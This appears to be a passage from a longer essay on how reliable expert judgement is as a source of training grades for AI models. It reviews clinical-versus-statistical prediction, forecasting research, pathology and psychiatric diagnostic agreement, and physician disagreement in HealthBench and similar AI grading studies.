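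The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues are close to this situation: one put safety first, one engagement and one culture. A developer could train on the safety-minded psychiatrist's grades for a crisis line and on a colleague's for a service that supports people through long-term therapy. If one model has to serve both, someone must decide how much weight to give each consideration. Averaging the grades also sets these weights, giving each psychiatrist a third, or more than a third to whichever of them uses the widest range of the scale.

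## Expert judgements checked against what later happened

The 75% and 90% accuracy rates for physicians in the worked examples so far were assumptions. Researchers can measure how often experts are right on some questions because the outcome eventually becomes known, such as whether a patient relapses or a government falls. Psychologists have scored professionals against such outcomes for more than 70 years, and have found that some professions do very well while others barely beat guessing.

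### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl thought clinicians went wrong partly because they ignored base rates. A clinician absorbed in one patient's history may forget how few similar patients become violent.

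Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), trace a tradition of scepticism about experts to this review. Kahneman belonged to that tradition, while Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They wrote the paper to find out where they disagreed. They also report a much larger comparison, a meta-analysis of 136 studies that Grove and colleagues published in 2000. Formulas were better in 63 of the studies, clinicians were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Clinicians therefore seldom beat formulas, though they often matched them. Formulas led by a wide margin on tasks that included diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts.

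A clinician could fairly object that the comparisons favoured the formulas. Kahneman and Klein point out that a formula needs a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, a large body of similar cases and conditions that stay much the same. Researchers could compare clinicians with formulas only where they had these things. The objection matters for the work that AI developers buy, since nobody can fit a formula to "a good reply to a frightened parent" without a record of which replies turned out well. It is a weaker defence of the clinicians' predictions, because in Meehl's studies the clinicians had more information than the formula and still did worse.

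One experiment partly avoids the complaint, because its formulas could be built without outcomes. Goldberg (1970) asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He had profiles of 861 patients and an independent diagnosis for each. He estimated how much weight each clinician gave to the test's 11 scales, then used those weights in a formula to judge new patients. Each clinician's formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

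This looks impossible, since the formula contains nothing that did not come from her. But she is inconsistent. Shown the same profile twice, she may give two different answers, whereas the formula always gives the same one. Suppose her judgement is the sum of a consistent part $S$ and a random error that has nothing to do with the truth $T$. Then

$$\text{corr}(\text{judgement}, T) = \text{corr}(S, T) \times \sqrt{r}$$

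where $r$ is the correlation between her judgements of the same cases on two occasions. If the consistent part has a correlation of 0.40 with the truth and $r$ is 0.6, her actual judgements have a correlation of only 0.31. A formula that captured the consistent part would get back to 0.40. It would also throw away any special insight she had into individual patients, so it could win only if most of what it threw away was noise.

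A reward model trained on one physician's choices also imitates a judge, and it might grade more accurately than she does for the same reason, but it would repeat her consistent errors. The analogy is limited because Goldberg's formulas had 11 inputs and nobody was training another system to exploit their mistakes.

Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide only marginally better than chance. Suicide is hard to predict partly because it is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 patients will attempt suicide in the next year, and a clinician recognises 80% of those 50 but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. She flags 1,035 patients, of whom 995 are false alarms. Her warnings are wrong 96% of the time, even though she is far better than the clinicians in the meta-analysis. Her record also understates her accuracy, because a correct warning counts as a false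 alarm if she then prevents the attempt.

### Political experts, weather forecasters and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a similar test on people who comment on politics. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and collected more than 82,000 predictions, both inside and outside their own fields. Collins reports in *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, that the experts barely did better than someone who knew nothing and gave each of three possible outcomes a probability of 33%. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, and those with more experience did no better than those with less.

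The experts beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but according to Kahneman and Klein, they did not beat untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting. Together, these comparisons suggest that some knowledge of politics helps, but that specialist knowledge adds very little. Kahneman and Klein blame the task more than the experts, since the twentieth century would have gone differently, in ways nobody can specify, if the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The experts could have acknowledged this unpredictability, but in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said his major finding was that they were "pretty seriously overconfident".

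Weather forecasters are the usual counterexample. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if it rains on 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, on 80% of the days when she says 80%, and so on. Murphy and Winkler reported in 1984 that meteorologists are well calibrated. Calibration alone is not enough, however. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone. Suppose a colleague says 80% on 30 days, of which 24 are wet; 10% on 60 days, of which 6 are wet; and 0% on 10 days, all of them dry. She is equally well calibrated, but she also separates wet days from dry ones, an ability that Tetlock scored as discrimination. The Brier score rewards both abilities:

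$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and her colleague 0.10. Discrimination matters most for training a model. A model can learn nothing from the grades of a physician who gives every reply the average mark for the batch, even though her grades are unbiased overall.

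In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), human forecasters predicted temperature and precipitation very accurately and agreed closely with one another. They outperformed the computer model then in operational use and did about as well as a linear regression. Accuracy depended much more on what was being forecast than on who made the forecast. However, Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters do worse at predicting hail.

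Tetlock's later work on political forecasting was more encouraging. In a project sponsored by the US intelligence community, he and his colleagues looked for people who forecast unusually well. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the data suggested "it's possible to spot talent and cultivate talent" in ways that earlier research had missed. People qualify as *superforecasters* by their record of accurate forecasts, whatever their profession, and some researchers hope to find "superjudges" of AI outputs in the same way.

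Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were equally accurate overall, according to the institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

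Domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated how quickly language models would improve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the AI outcomes that occurred, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. For a single event that happens, those probabilities would produce Brier scores of 0.57 and 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would produce.

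The domain experts may have been less wrong because they knew more about AI. But people may also tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made these experts' forecasts more accurate in a period of fast progress. One trend that ran faster than expected could also have settled several of the AI questions, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. The tournament gives a developer who is hiring experts little reason to think that a professional title or a good general forecasting record guarantees sound judgement about a fast-moving subject.

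### The conditions under which experts become skilled

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trustworthy intuition. The first is a stable relationship between what an expert can observe and what happens next. They call an environment with such cues "high-validity", so "validity" here describes the environment rather than the judgement. The second condition is enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn those cues. For example, a burning building gives signs before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. Traders have no such signs for share prices, because if public information predicted a price, the price would already have moved.

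A regular environment may still be uncertain. Poker players lose many hands that they played well, but good play wins often enough for them to learn it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he infected the patients, not because his judgement was any good.

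Where both conditions hold, experts may know more than they can say. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. The researchers questioned them in detail about particular incidents and identified a set of cues. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Other nurses later learned the cues from a training programme. A physician writing a rubric for replies about sick babies may likewise leave out cues she relies on, and questions about specific replies that worried her might bring them to light.

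The developer can't rely on her own sense of certainty to know which of her judgements to trust. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he had come to know each one and could predict how the man would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but he still felt certain. He and Klein conclude that confidence often reflects how coherent a story is, even when the evidence behind it is weak.

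Professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm. An auditor who is good with accounts receivable may be poor at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may be able to judge a company's prospects but not whether its shares are cheap. By the same reasoning, a physician who is excellent at examining feverish babies may not be good at predicting what a parent will do after reading a message about a baby's fever.

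### Applying the conditions to work that developers buy

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had reached the same conclusion while trying to explain why two groups of psychologists disagreed about experts. He observed that researchers who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had looked at fields such as physics, which led them to different verdicts. According to Kahneman and Klein, his good performers included livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters, accountants and photo interpreters. His poor performers included stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under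 specifiable conditions.

Shanteau listed ten features of tasks at which experts tend to do well. The table applies them to three kinds of work that AI developers pay for. The entries for these three are rough and are not Shanteau's.

| Experts tend to do well when | Reading a scan | Predicting a court's decision | Rating a reply to a distressed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The material does not change | Yes | Partly | Partly |
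| The decision concerns things, not behaviour | Yes | No | No |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Partly | Partly | No |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Often | Sometimes | No |
| People expect some errors | Partly | Yes | No |
| The task repeats | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Feedback is available | Sometimes | Yes, but late | Hardly ever |
| Objective analysis is available | Yes | Partly | No |
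| The problem divides into parts | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Decision aids are common | Yes | No | No |

A radiologist reads thousands of similar still images, and a biopsy or later scan can show whether she was right. But she may not hear the result, and the feedback she does get is skewed. Surgeons usually biopsy a lump only if someone has called it suspicious, so she learns about her false alarms but may never learn about a cancer she judged harmless. A developer can get around this by mixing scans with known outcomes into the ones she reads.

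Court decisions are public, so predictions about them are easy to score. But a ruling may take years, the parties may settle first, and the court may rule on a different argument from the one a lawyer expected. A lawyer who brings hundreds of similar claims before the same few judges has a fair chance of learning to predict their rulings. A professor predicting a landmark constitutional ruling is closer to one of Tetlock's experts. Both might hold the same degree, so it would be wiser to have each of them predict some pending cases, and check the predictions against the rulings, than to judge them by their credentials.

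Rating a reply to a distressed user fails nearly every test. Jafari and colleagues point out that the consequences unfold over months and years after the rating, and that the same reply may help one person and harm another who differs in ways the rater cannot see. A psychiatrist seeing a patient can draw on body language and years of history, but when rating a reply she has only one piece of text. Professional guidance on assessing risk is not much help either, since it concerns the care of a patient over time and does not cover how to grade a single message. This is another case of fractionated expertise, because psychiatrists have long experience with patients but almost no experience of finding out how a message from an AI system affected someone. This may partly explain why the three psychiatrists in that study graded so differently.

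### One good judgement says little about the next

Even within a task that suits experts, strong performance on one case does not reliably predict performance on the next. Researchers in medical education call this *case specificity*. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, trace the idea to Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, who reported in 1978 that a physician's performance on one case did not predict performance on another. The paper also cites Norman and colleagues (2006), who studied 6,342 medical students and attributed about 80% of the error variance to individual test items. Error variance here is the variation in scores not due to differences in the students' general ability.

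One explanation is that diagnosis depends heavily on knowledge of the particular disease, and a doctor's knowledge is uneven. She may know infant fever thoroughly but be unsure about thyroid disease. Her credential reflects something like her average ability across all the cases she might meet, while the developer is paying for her judgement of a single case.

Averages are still measurable, provided that the test is long enough. If the correlation between physicians' scores on any two cases is $\rho$, the correlation between their scores on two separate sets of $n$ cases is

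$$\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, the developer learns almost nothing from a single case. Scores on two sets of ten cases have a correlation of 0.53, and each set needs 36 cases for the correlation to reach 0.80. Scores on a five-question screening test, however hard, would depend mostly on which five questions were chosen.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the same pattern in HealthBench, using 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation, the criterion for 15.8%, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8%. They call this last figure "strikingly consistent" with the one for the medical students. The match is weaker than it looks, because the students' figure refers to error, while much of the 81.8% may be real differences in whether replies met their criterion.

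In the same data, physicians who graded within their own specialty were no less likely to disagree with a colleague than those who graded outside it. But the researchers had to infer specialties from the cases each physician received, and they warn that the test could easily have missed a real effect.

### When there is no outcome to check

Studies of this kind cover only questions whose answers later become known, which excludes most of the questions developers hire experts for. The unflattering results are still a reason for caution on those questions, because if researchers cannot find out whether an expert was right, she has probably had trouble finding out too. By Kahneman and Klein's second condition, her judgement then deserves less trust. Experts can learn in other ways, for instance from a supervisor who criticises their first drafts, but this teaches them the profession's standard,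 including any mistakes in it.

Much of the grading also involves no forecasting. If a reply gives a paracetamol dose for a baby who weighs six kilograms, a physician can check it by looking up the correct dose and doing the arithmetic. Tetlock's results have almost no bearing on her ability to do that. They matter more when she has to predict whether a parent will understand the advice, or whether reading it will make a suicidal user safer.

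A more hopeful argument is that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Kahneman and Klein describe a test in which people look for one word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few find "sky", yet everyone accepts it on hearing it. In chess, weaker grandmasters can follow a champion's idea when someone leads them through it, even though they could not have found it. HealthBench supports the argument less than it seems to. Physicians agreed about replies that were clearly good or clearly bad and split on borderline ones, but Borgohain and Mariathas measured a reply's quality by the physicians' own grades, which partly guarantees that result. When they left out the grade in question, quality explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

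The argument is weakest for wrong answers that look right. Kahneman and Klein cite a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, and adding the two prices would expose the mistake in seconds. About half the students at the most selective American universities, and up to 90% at somewhat less selective ones, gave a wrong answer without checking it, though all of them could have recognised the error.

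A physician grading her hundredth fluent reply of the day may also miss a wrong dose for a baby, and reinforcement learning favours replies whose errors she misses. For groups that have stopped looking for faults in a plan, Klein suggests a premortem, in which they are told that the plan has failed disastrously and have two minutes to write down why. A developer could likewise ask graders to suppose that the reply harmed the baby and to explain how.

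## How far experts agree with one another and with themselves

Developers can seldom check the judgements they buy against a later outcome, but they can check whether two experts give the same answer and whether one expert gives the same answer twice. Doctors ran both checks on their own diagnoses long before they began grading AI, and the results show how much agreement a developer can reasonably expect.

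### Breast biopsies

Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists in eight US states each examined slides from 60 breast biopsies and put each slide in one of four categories, from harmless to invasive cancer. Three specialists had already studied the 240 slides used in the study and settled on a reference diagnosis for each. The pathologists matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but the rate was 96% for invasive cancer and only 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it). Borgohain and Mariathas cite this result as a precedent for the disagreement they found among physicians grading AI.

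The overall figure depends on the choice of slides. The researchers deliberately chose specimens that were fairly hard to interpret, so the study may overstate how often pathologists go wrong, according to *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary on the US patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet. The differences would still matter to patients. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), cancer cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. The ASCO Post reports an estimate from the same data that the panel would have given a milder diagnosis to one in five women diagnosed with DCIS from a single slide.

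The panel's verdicts were uncertain too. The three specialists were unanimous on only 75% of the slides before they met to discuss them. On 17 of the slides they had disagreed about, the panel's final diagnosis differed from the most common diagnosis among the 115 pathologists. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. That fits Kahneman and Klein's condition that skill needs practice, but busy pathologists may also have learned the same conventions as the specialists.

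At least nine months later, 49 of the pathologists read their slides again.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist agrees with herself | Two pathologists agree |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

For atypia, pathologists contradicted their own earlier readings 47% of the time and a colleague's 57%. So roughly four-fifths of the disagreement between colleagues would have occurred even if one person had done both readings. For the other diagnoses, the share is about 70% to 76%. Some pathologists may have changed their standards in nine months, but two conflicting diagnoses don't by themselves show that the pathologists belong to different schools of thought.

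Experts can agree with themselves much more often when the question is narrower. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists judged whether lung-cancer samples passed set thresholds for a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. When they read the samples again a day later, they repeated their own answer 95.9% of the time for a 1% threshold and 91.4% for a 50% threshold. Memory may have helped, but these pathologists had also just trained on one precise question, whereas the breast pathologists received no standard definitions and had to divide a continuum into categories.

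### Psychiatric diagnoses

Psychiatrists have worried about agreement for longer than most doctors. According to Jafari and colleagues, the profession created its diagnostic manual, the DSM, partly because clinicians kept diagnosing the same patients differently. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes tests of the fifth edition before its publication that year. The trials took place at eleven academic centres. Two clinicians at the same centre interviewed a patient on separate occasions, in their usual way, and each made a diagnosis.

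Agreement in the trials varied widely by diagnosis. Seemüller, in the collection *DSM-5*, lists kappas (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (which includes dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder. For major depression, one of the most common psychiatric diagnoses, kappa was 0.28. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* records that critics focused on this figure, which was "questionable" on the trials' own scale.

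If two clinicians each diagnose depression in a quarter of patients, the second would confirm 46% of the first one's diagnoses at a kappa of 0.28 and 84% at a kappa of 0.78.

Two clinicians could disagree here without either being careless. According to Psychiatric News (2012), David Kupfer, who chaired the task force behind the manual, pointed out that depression and anxiety often accompany other disorders and that their symptoms can fluctuate over several weeks. A patient might have improved by the second interview, or might have told the second clinician something she had kept from the first. The slides in the biopsy study did not change between readings, so changes in the material cannot explain the pathologists' disagreements. The same applies to physicians grading a stored AI reply, since its text does not change either.

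### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Borgohain and Mariathas take their terms for these differences from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021). *Level noise* comes from consistent differences between people, such as one physician being harsher than another about everything. *Pattern noise* comes from individual reactions to particular cases. A physician who once missed meningitis might judge replies about infant fever severely and the rest leniently. *Occasion noise* is variation in one person's judgement of the same case at different times, perhaps because she is tired or has just read a much worse reply.

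A grade can then be written as a sum:

$$y = q + \ell + p + o$$

Here $q$ is what the reply deserves plus any bias that all physicians share, $\ell$ is the physician's general harshness or leniency, $p$ is her particular reaction to this reply, and $o$ is the effect of the day. If the four parts are independent, the difference between two physicians' grades of one reply has a variance of

$$2(\sigma_\ell^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_o^2)$$

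When one physician grades the same reply twice, her harshness and her reaction to the reply affect both grades equally, so the difference between the grades has a variance of only $2\sigma_o^2$. A developer who collects repeat grades can therefore work out how much of the disagreement is occasion noise.

The developer's remedy depends on the type of noise. Level noise is the easiest to remove. It disappears when a physician compares two replies, because she is equally harsh on both. Subtracting her average grade from each of her grades has much the same effect. Asking one physician to grade a reply several times would reduce occasion noise but not her pattern noise. To reduce pattern noise, the developer needs more physicians. If one physician supplies all the grades on infant fever, the model will learn her reactions as though they were medical facts.

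### How physicians graded HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 HealthBench grades covering 29,511 cases. Each case is one AI reply judged against one of 34 criteria.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They gave passing grades 77% of the time, and two physicians grading at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore roughly 0.36. This estimate assumes that every case had two graders, which was true of 94.1% of them.

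OpenAI's researchers, whose paper Borgohain and Mariathas quote, listed many possible causes of disagreement between physicians, including vague criteria, ambiguous conversations, and differences in specialty, risk tolerance and communication style. They reported agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, and the same range between physicians and the AI grader. Their measure evidently differs from the one that gave 22.5% disagreement, since that would mean 77.5% agreement.

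The list of causes did not show how much each contributed. In the later analysis, the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained by either. Borgohain and Mariathas treat this remainder as pattern noise and occasion noise, which overstates the noise because their statistical model had no term for the quality of the individual reply. If one reply clearly asks the baby's age and another clearly doesn't, two physicians will both pass the first and fail the second, and the remainder will include this legitimate difference.

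The disagreement rate gives a rough way to separate the two. For yes-or-no grades with a 77% pass rate, the total variance is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177. When two people grade each case, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or 0.113, which is 64% of the total. The other 36% is variation between cases that physicians recognised in common. Subtracting the known shares gives this approximate division:

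| Source of variation in grades | Share |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are harder to meet than others | 16% |
| Some replies meet a given criterion and others do not, as physicians agree | 21% |
| Some physicians are generally harsher (level noise) | 2% |
| Pattern noise and occasion noise | 61% |

By this estimate, about a quarter of the unexplained 81.8% is real information about the replies, most is noise, and very little comes from physicians' general harshness. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so dismissing them would do almost nothing to make a developer's grades more consistent.

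HealthBench can't show how the 61% divides between pattern noise and occasion noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained variation, based on the pathologists' 53% self-agreement on atypia. The comparison with pathology would support an even higher figure, since most of the disagreement between pathologists also appeared when one of them read a slide twice. But grading prose is a different task, and only repeat grading would show the actual split.

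The researchers also tried to predict which cases would be disputed. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method, much less than its share of the variation in whether a reply passed. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, for criteria about seeking missing context and lowest, at 19.2%, for those about expressing uncertainty. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for a value judgement than on factual ones. Given a random pair of one disputed and one undisputed case, a model that combined such features, including the length of the reply, identified the disputed case only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing.

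### Borderline replies and missing facts

Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of physicians' judgements that were passes, and found that disagreement plotted against quality followed an upside-down U. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases where the share of passes was above 94% and on 38.5% of cases where it was below half.

Arithmetic alone would produce much of this curve. If two physicians each passed a reply independently and at random with probability $p$, they would disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p$ is 0.5 and under 10% when $p$ is 0.95. A reply that divides physicians must have a middling pass rate, whatever its merits. Borderline replies are probably harder to grade, but the curve is weak evidence of that.

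The more useful finding concerns missing information. A separate group of physicians had labelled some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. In some, the user had left out a relevant fact or phrased the question unclearly. In others, the uncertainty was medical, and more detail from the user would not have removed it. These labels did not depend on the grades, so they avoid the circularity in the measure of quality.

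| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of disagreement were 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 when information was missing and 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 when there was no uncertainty. The ratio of these odds, calculated before rounding, was 2.55. For medical uncertainty, the odds ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), which is practically no effect.

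The message about the feverish baby suggests why. The parent didn't give the baby's age, so one physician may picture a seven-week-old and fail a reply that recommends waiting until tomorrow, while another pictures a two-year-old and passes it. They might still agree completely about how to treat either child. If the parent gives every relevant detail but medical research has not settled which of two treatments is better, both physicians can recognise that the evidence is unsettled and see whether the reply says so. The low disagreement on criteria about expressing uncertainty is consistent with this explanation, though Borgohain and Mariathas did not test it directly.

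No one randomly removed facts from the conversations, so those with missing information may have differed in other ways. For example, they may have been graded more often on criteria about seeking context, on which physicians disagreed most. The labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Still, supplying the missing facts costs little compared with hiring more physicians, and a developer could test the benefit by asking physicians to grade the same reply with and without the baby's age.

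### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Differences in how harshly graders scored overall hardly mattered in HealthBench, but they mattered a great deal among the three psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues. Each psychiatrist graded the same 360 replies from four AI models to messages describing problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and addiction. They used a five-point scale for each of eight factors: severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries and actionability. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going over the rating scales together and practising on examples.

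The poor intraclass correlations mentioned earlier ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' grades raised them to between 0.223 and 0.556, still below the 0.60 that researchers customarily call good. Jafari and colleagues used a version of the measure that counts one grader's consistent harshness as disagreement, so subtracting each psychiatrist's average from their grades would have raised some of these figures.

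Subtracting each expert's average grade would not have fixed the grades for boundaries, which concerned how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, called Expert C in the paper, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, so her adjusted grades would still show almost nothing about which replies she thought better. Expert A spread her grades across 3, 4 and 5. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A gave a 4.

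The interviews explained why. Expert C gave a high grade only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and few replies did. Expert A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the two hold irreconcilable views about the proper role of AI. But both rules are easy to apply, and the psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a reply contains a reminder and whether it suggests professional help. A rubric with one item for each would produce reliable grades. The psychiatrists would still disagree about how much weight to give the reminder, but the developer could see that disagreement and decide what to do about it.

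The other factors are harder to separate. Expert B, who cared most about keeping people engaged, worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and never try again. She also said that she has to imagine who is receiving a reply when she grades it, and that a colleague might imagine someone else. Because of this missing information, some of the disagreement the paper attributes to clinical outlook may have come from psychiatrists picturing different patients.

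The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies where a mistake would be most serious. Their grades differed from their mean by an average of 0.602 points on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 on those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.566 on those about self-harm, compared with 0.461 on those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The differences between topics are small. Grades of 4, 4 and 5 would give a figure of 0.44, and grades of 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.67, so every topic falls between the two. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, but choosing topics from near the top and bottom of a list of ten makes a chance difference more likely.

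The claim that each psychiatrist had a coherent outlook also needs some caution. The interviews took place after the grading, so the psychiatrists may have constructed a philosophy to fit their grades. The paper is also inconsistent about its scales. It first describes 5 as the best grade on every factor, but later treats high grades for harm as meaning more harm. Expert C gave the highest grades for harm. This fits her strictness about boundaries if it means she was the most worried of the three, but much less well if it means she thought the replies the least dangerous.

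The study used only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common any outlook is. Each psychiatrist graded every reply only once, so some of the apparent differences between them could be occasion noise. Such noise is unlikely to explain 332 grades of 2, but it could plausibly explain many of the one-point differences on empathy or relevance.

### Graders outside medicine

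*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, including law, finance, engineering and journalism. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done. Others in the same occupation then compared work by people and by AI models without being told which was which.

Two graders agreed 71% of the time. If each piece of work were equally likely to win and there were no ties, graders choosing at random would agree half the time, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42. Haste is unlikely to explain the disagreements, because each comparison took over an hour on average.

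The graders considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Among the best models, Claude Opus 4.1 was particularly good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Two accountants could therefore choose different winners without either making a mistake, if one cares most about the figures and the other about whether a client can read the report. Patwardhan and colleagues asked graders to explain their choices in detail, so a developer with such records could check how often this happens.

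Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an AI grader to imitate the experts' comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. The gap in accuracy could be wider. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer and all errors are independent. Two experts who are each right 82% of the time would then agree 71% of the time, and an AI grader that agreed with such an expert 66% of the time would be right about 75% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts over the AI grader.

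Lin and colleagues are among the few to have asked experts to grade AI-generated material twice. They had nine computing experts score business proposals, and about three months later had experts score some of them again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, but all three percentages are exact eighths, so there may have been as few as eight. The result justifies a larger test but isn't a reliable estimate of how often experts change their minds.

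Lin and colleagues argue that a model has trouble learning an expert's standard partly because that standard changes. Across various stages of adjustment, their model matched experts' exact scores 36% of the time for technical validity, 34% for market size, and only 4% for innovativeness. They suggest that technical validity can be judged from the proposal, whereas innovativeness requires knowledge of what else exists. But market size seems to require at least as much outside knowledge. These figures are also only indirect evidence about the experts, because experts may agree on a score that a small model can't predict.

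### Noise, missing information or different standards

When two physicians give different grades, they may be making random errors, filling in missing facts differently or applying different standards. If the errors are random, the developer should collect more grades and combine them. If facts are missing, she should rewrite the question. If the physicians' standards differ, more grades will only show more precisely how the profession is divided, and she has to choose a standard or keep the different answers separate.

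A single round of grading usually can't distinguish these explanations, because all of them produce the same split vote. The developer could distinguish them by having the same physicians grade a random sample of replies twice, several weeks apart. For the second round, she would randomly divide the replies into three groups. Physicians would see the first group unchanged and the second with the missing fact added, such as the baby's age. They would also see the third group unchanged, but would grade it by a colleague's written standard.

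| Main cause of disagreement | Group shown unchanged | Group with fact added | Group graded by one physician's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion noise | Physicians often contradict their own earlier grades | Little improvement beyond the unchanged group | Little improvement beyond the unchanged group |
| Missing information | Physicians mostly repeat their grades | Disagreement falls sharply | Little improvement |
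| Different standards | Physicians mostly repeat their grades | Little improvement | Disagreement falls sharply |

Without the unchanged group, the developer might credit the baby's age for an improvement that would have happened anyway. The risk is higher if she regrades only the replies that had split the physicians, because many of those splits would disappear by chance. A random sample reduces this problem, and comparing the other groups with the unchanged one accounts for the rest.

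Real disagreements usually have several causes. A clear written standard may also reduce noise, because physicians no longer have to decide what matters each time. If each physician's judgements are consistent but physicians still disagree with one another after receiving the missing fact and a common standard, they may differ in what they know. For example, one may have read the latest guideline on infant fever and the other may not. Telling them the baby's age or having them agree to put safety first won't resolve that difference.

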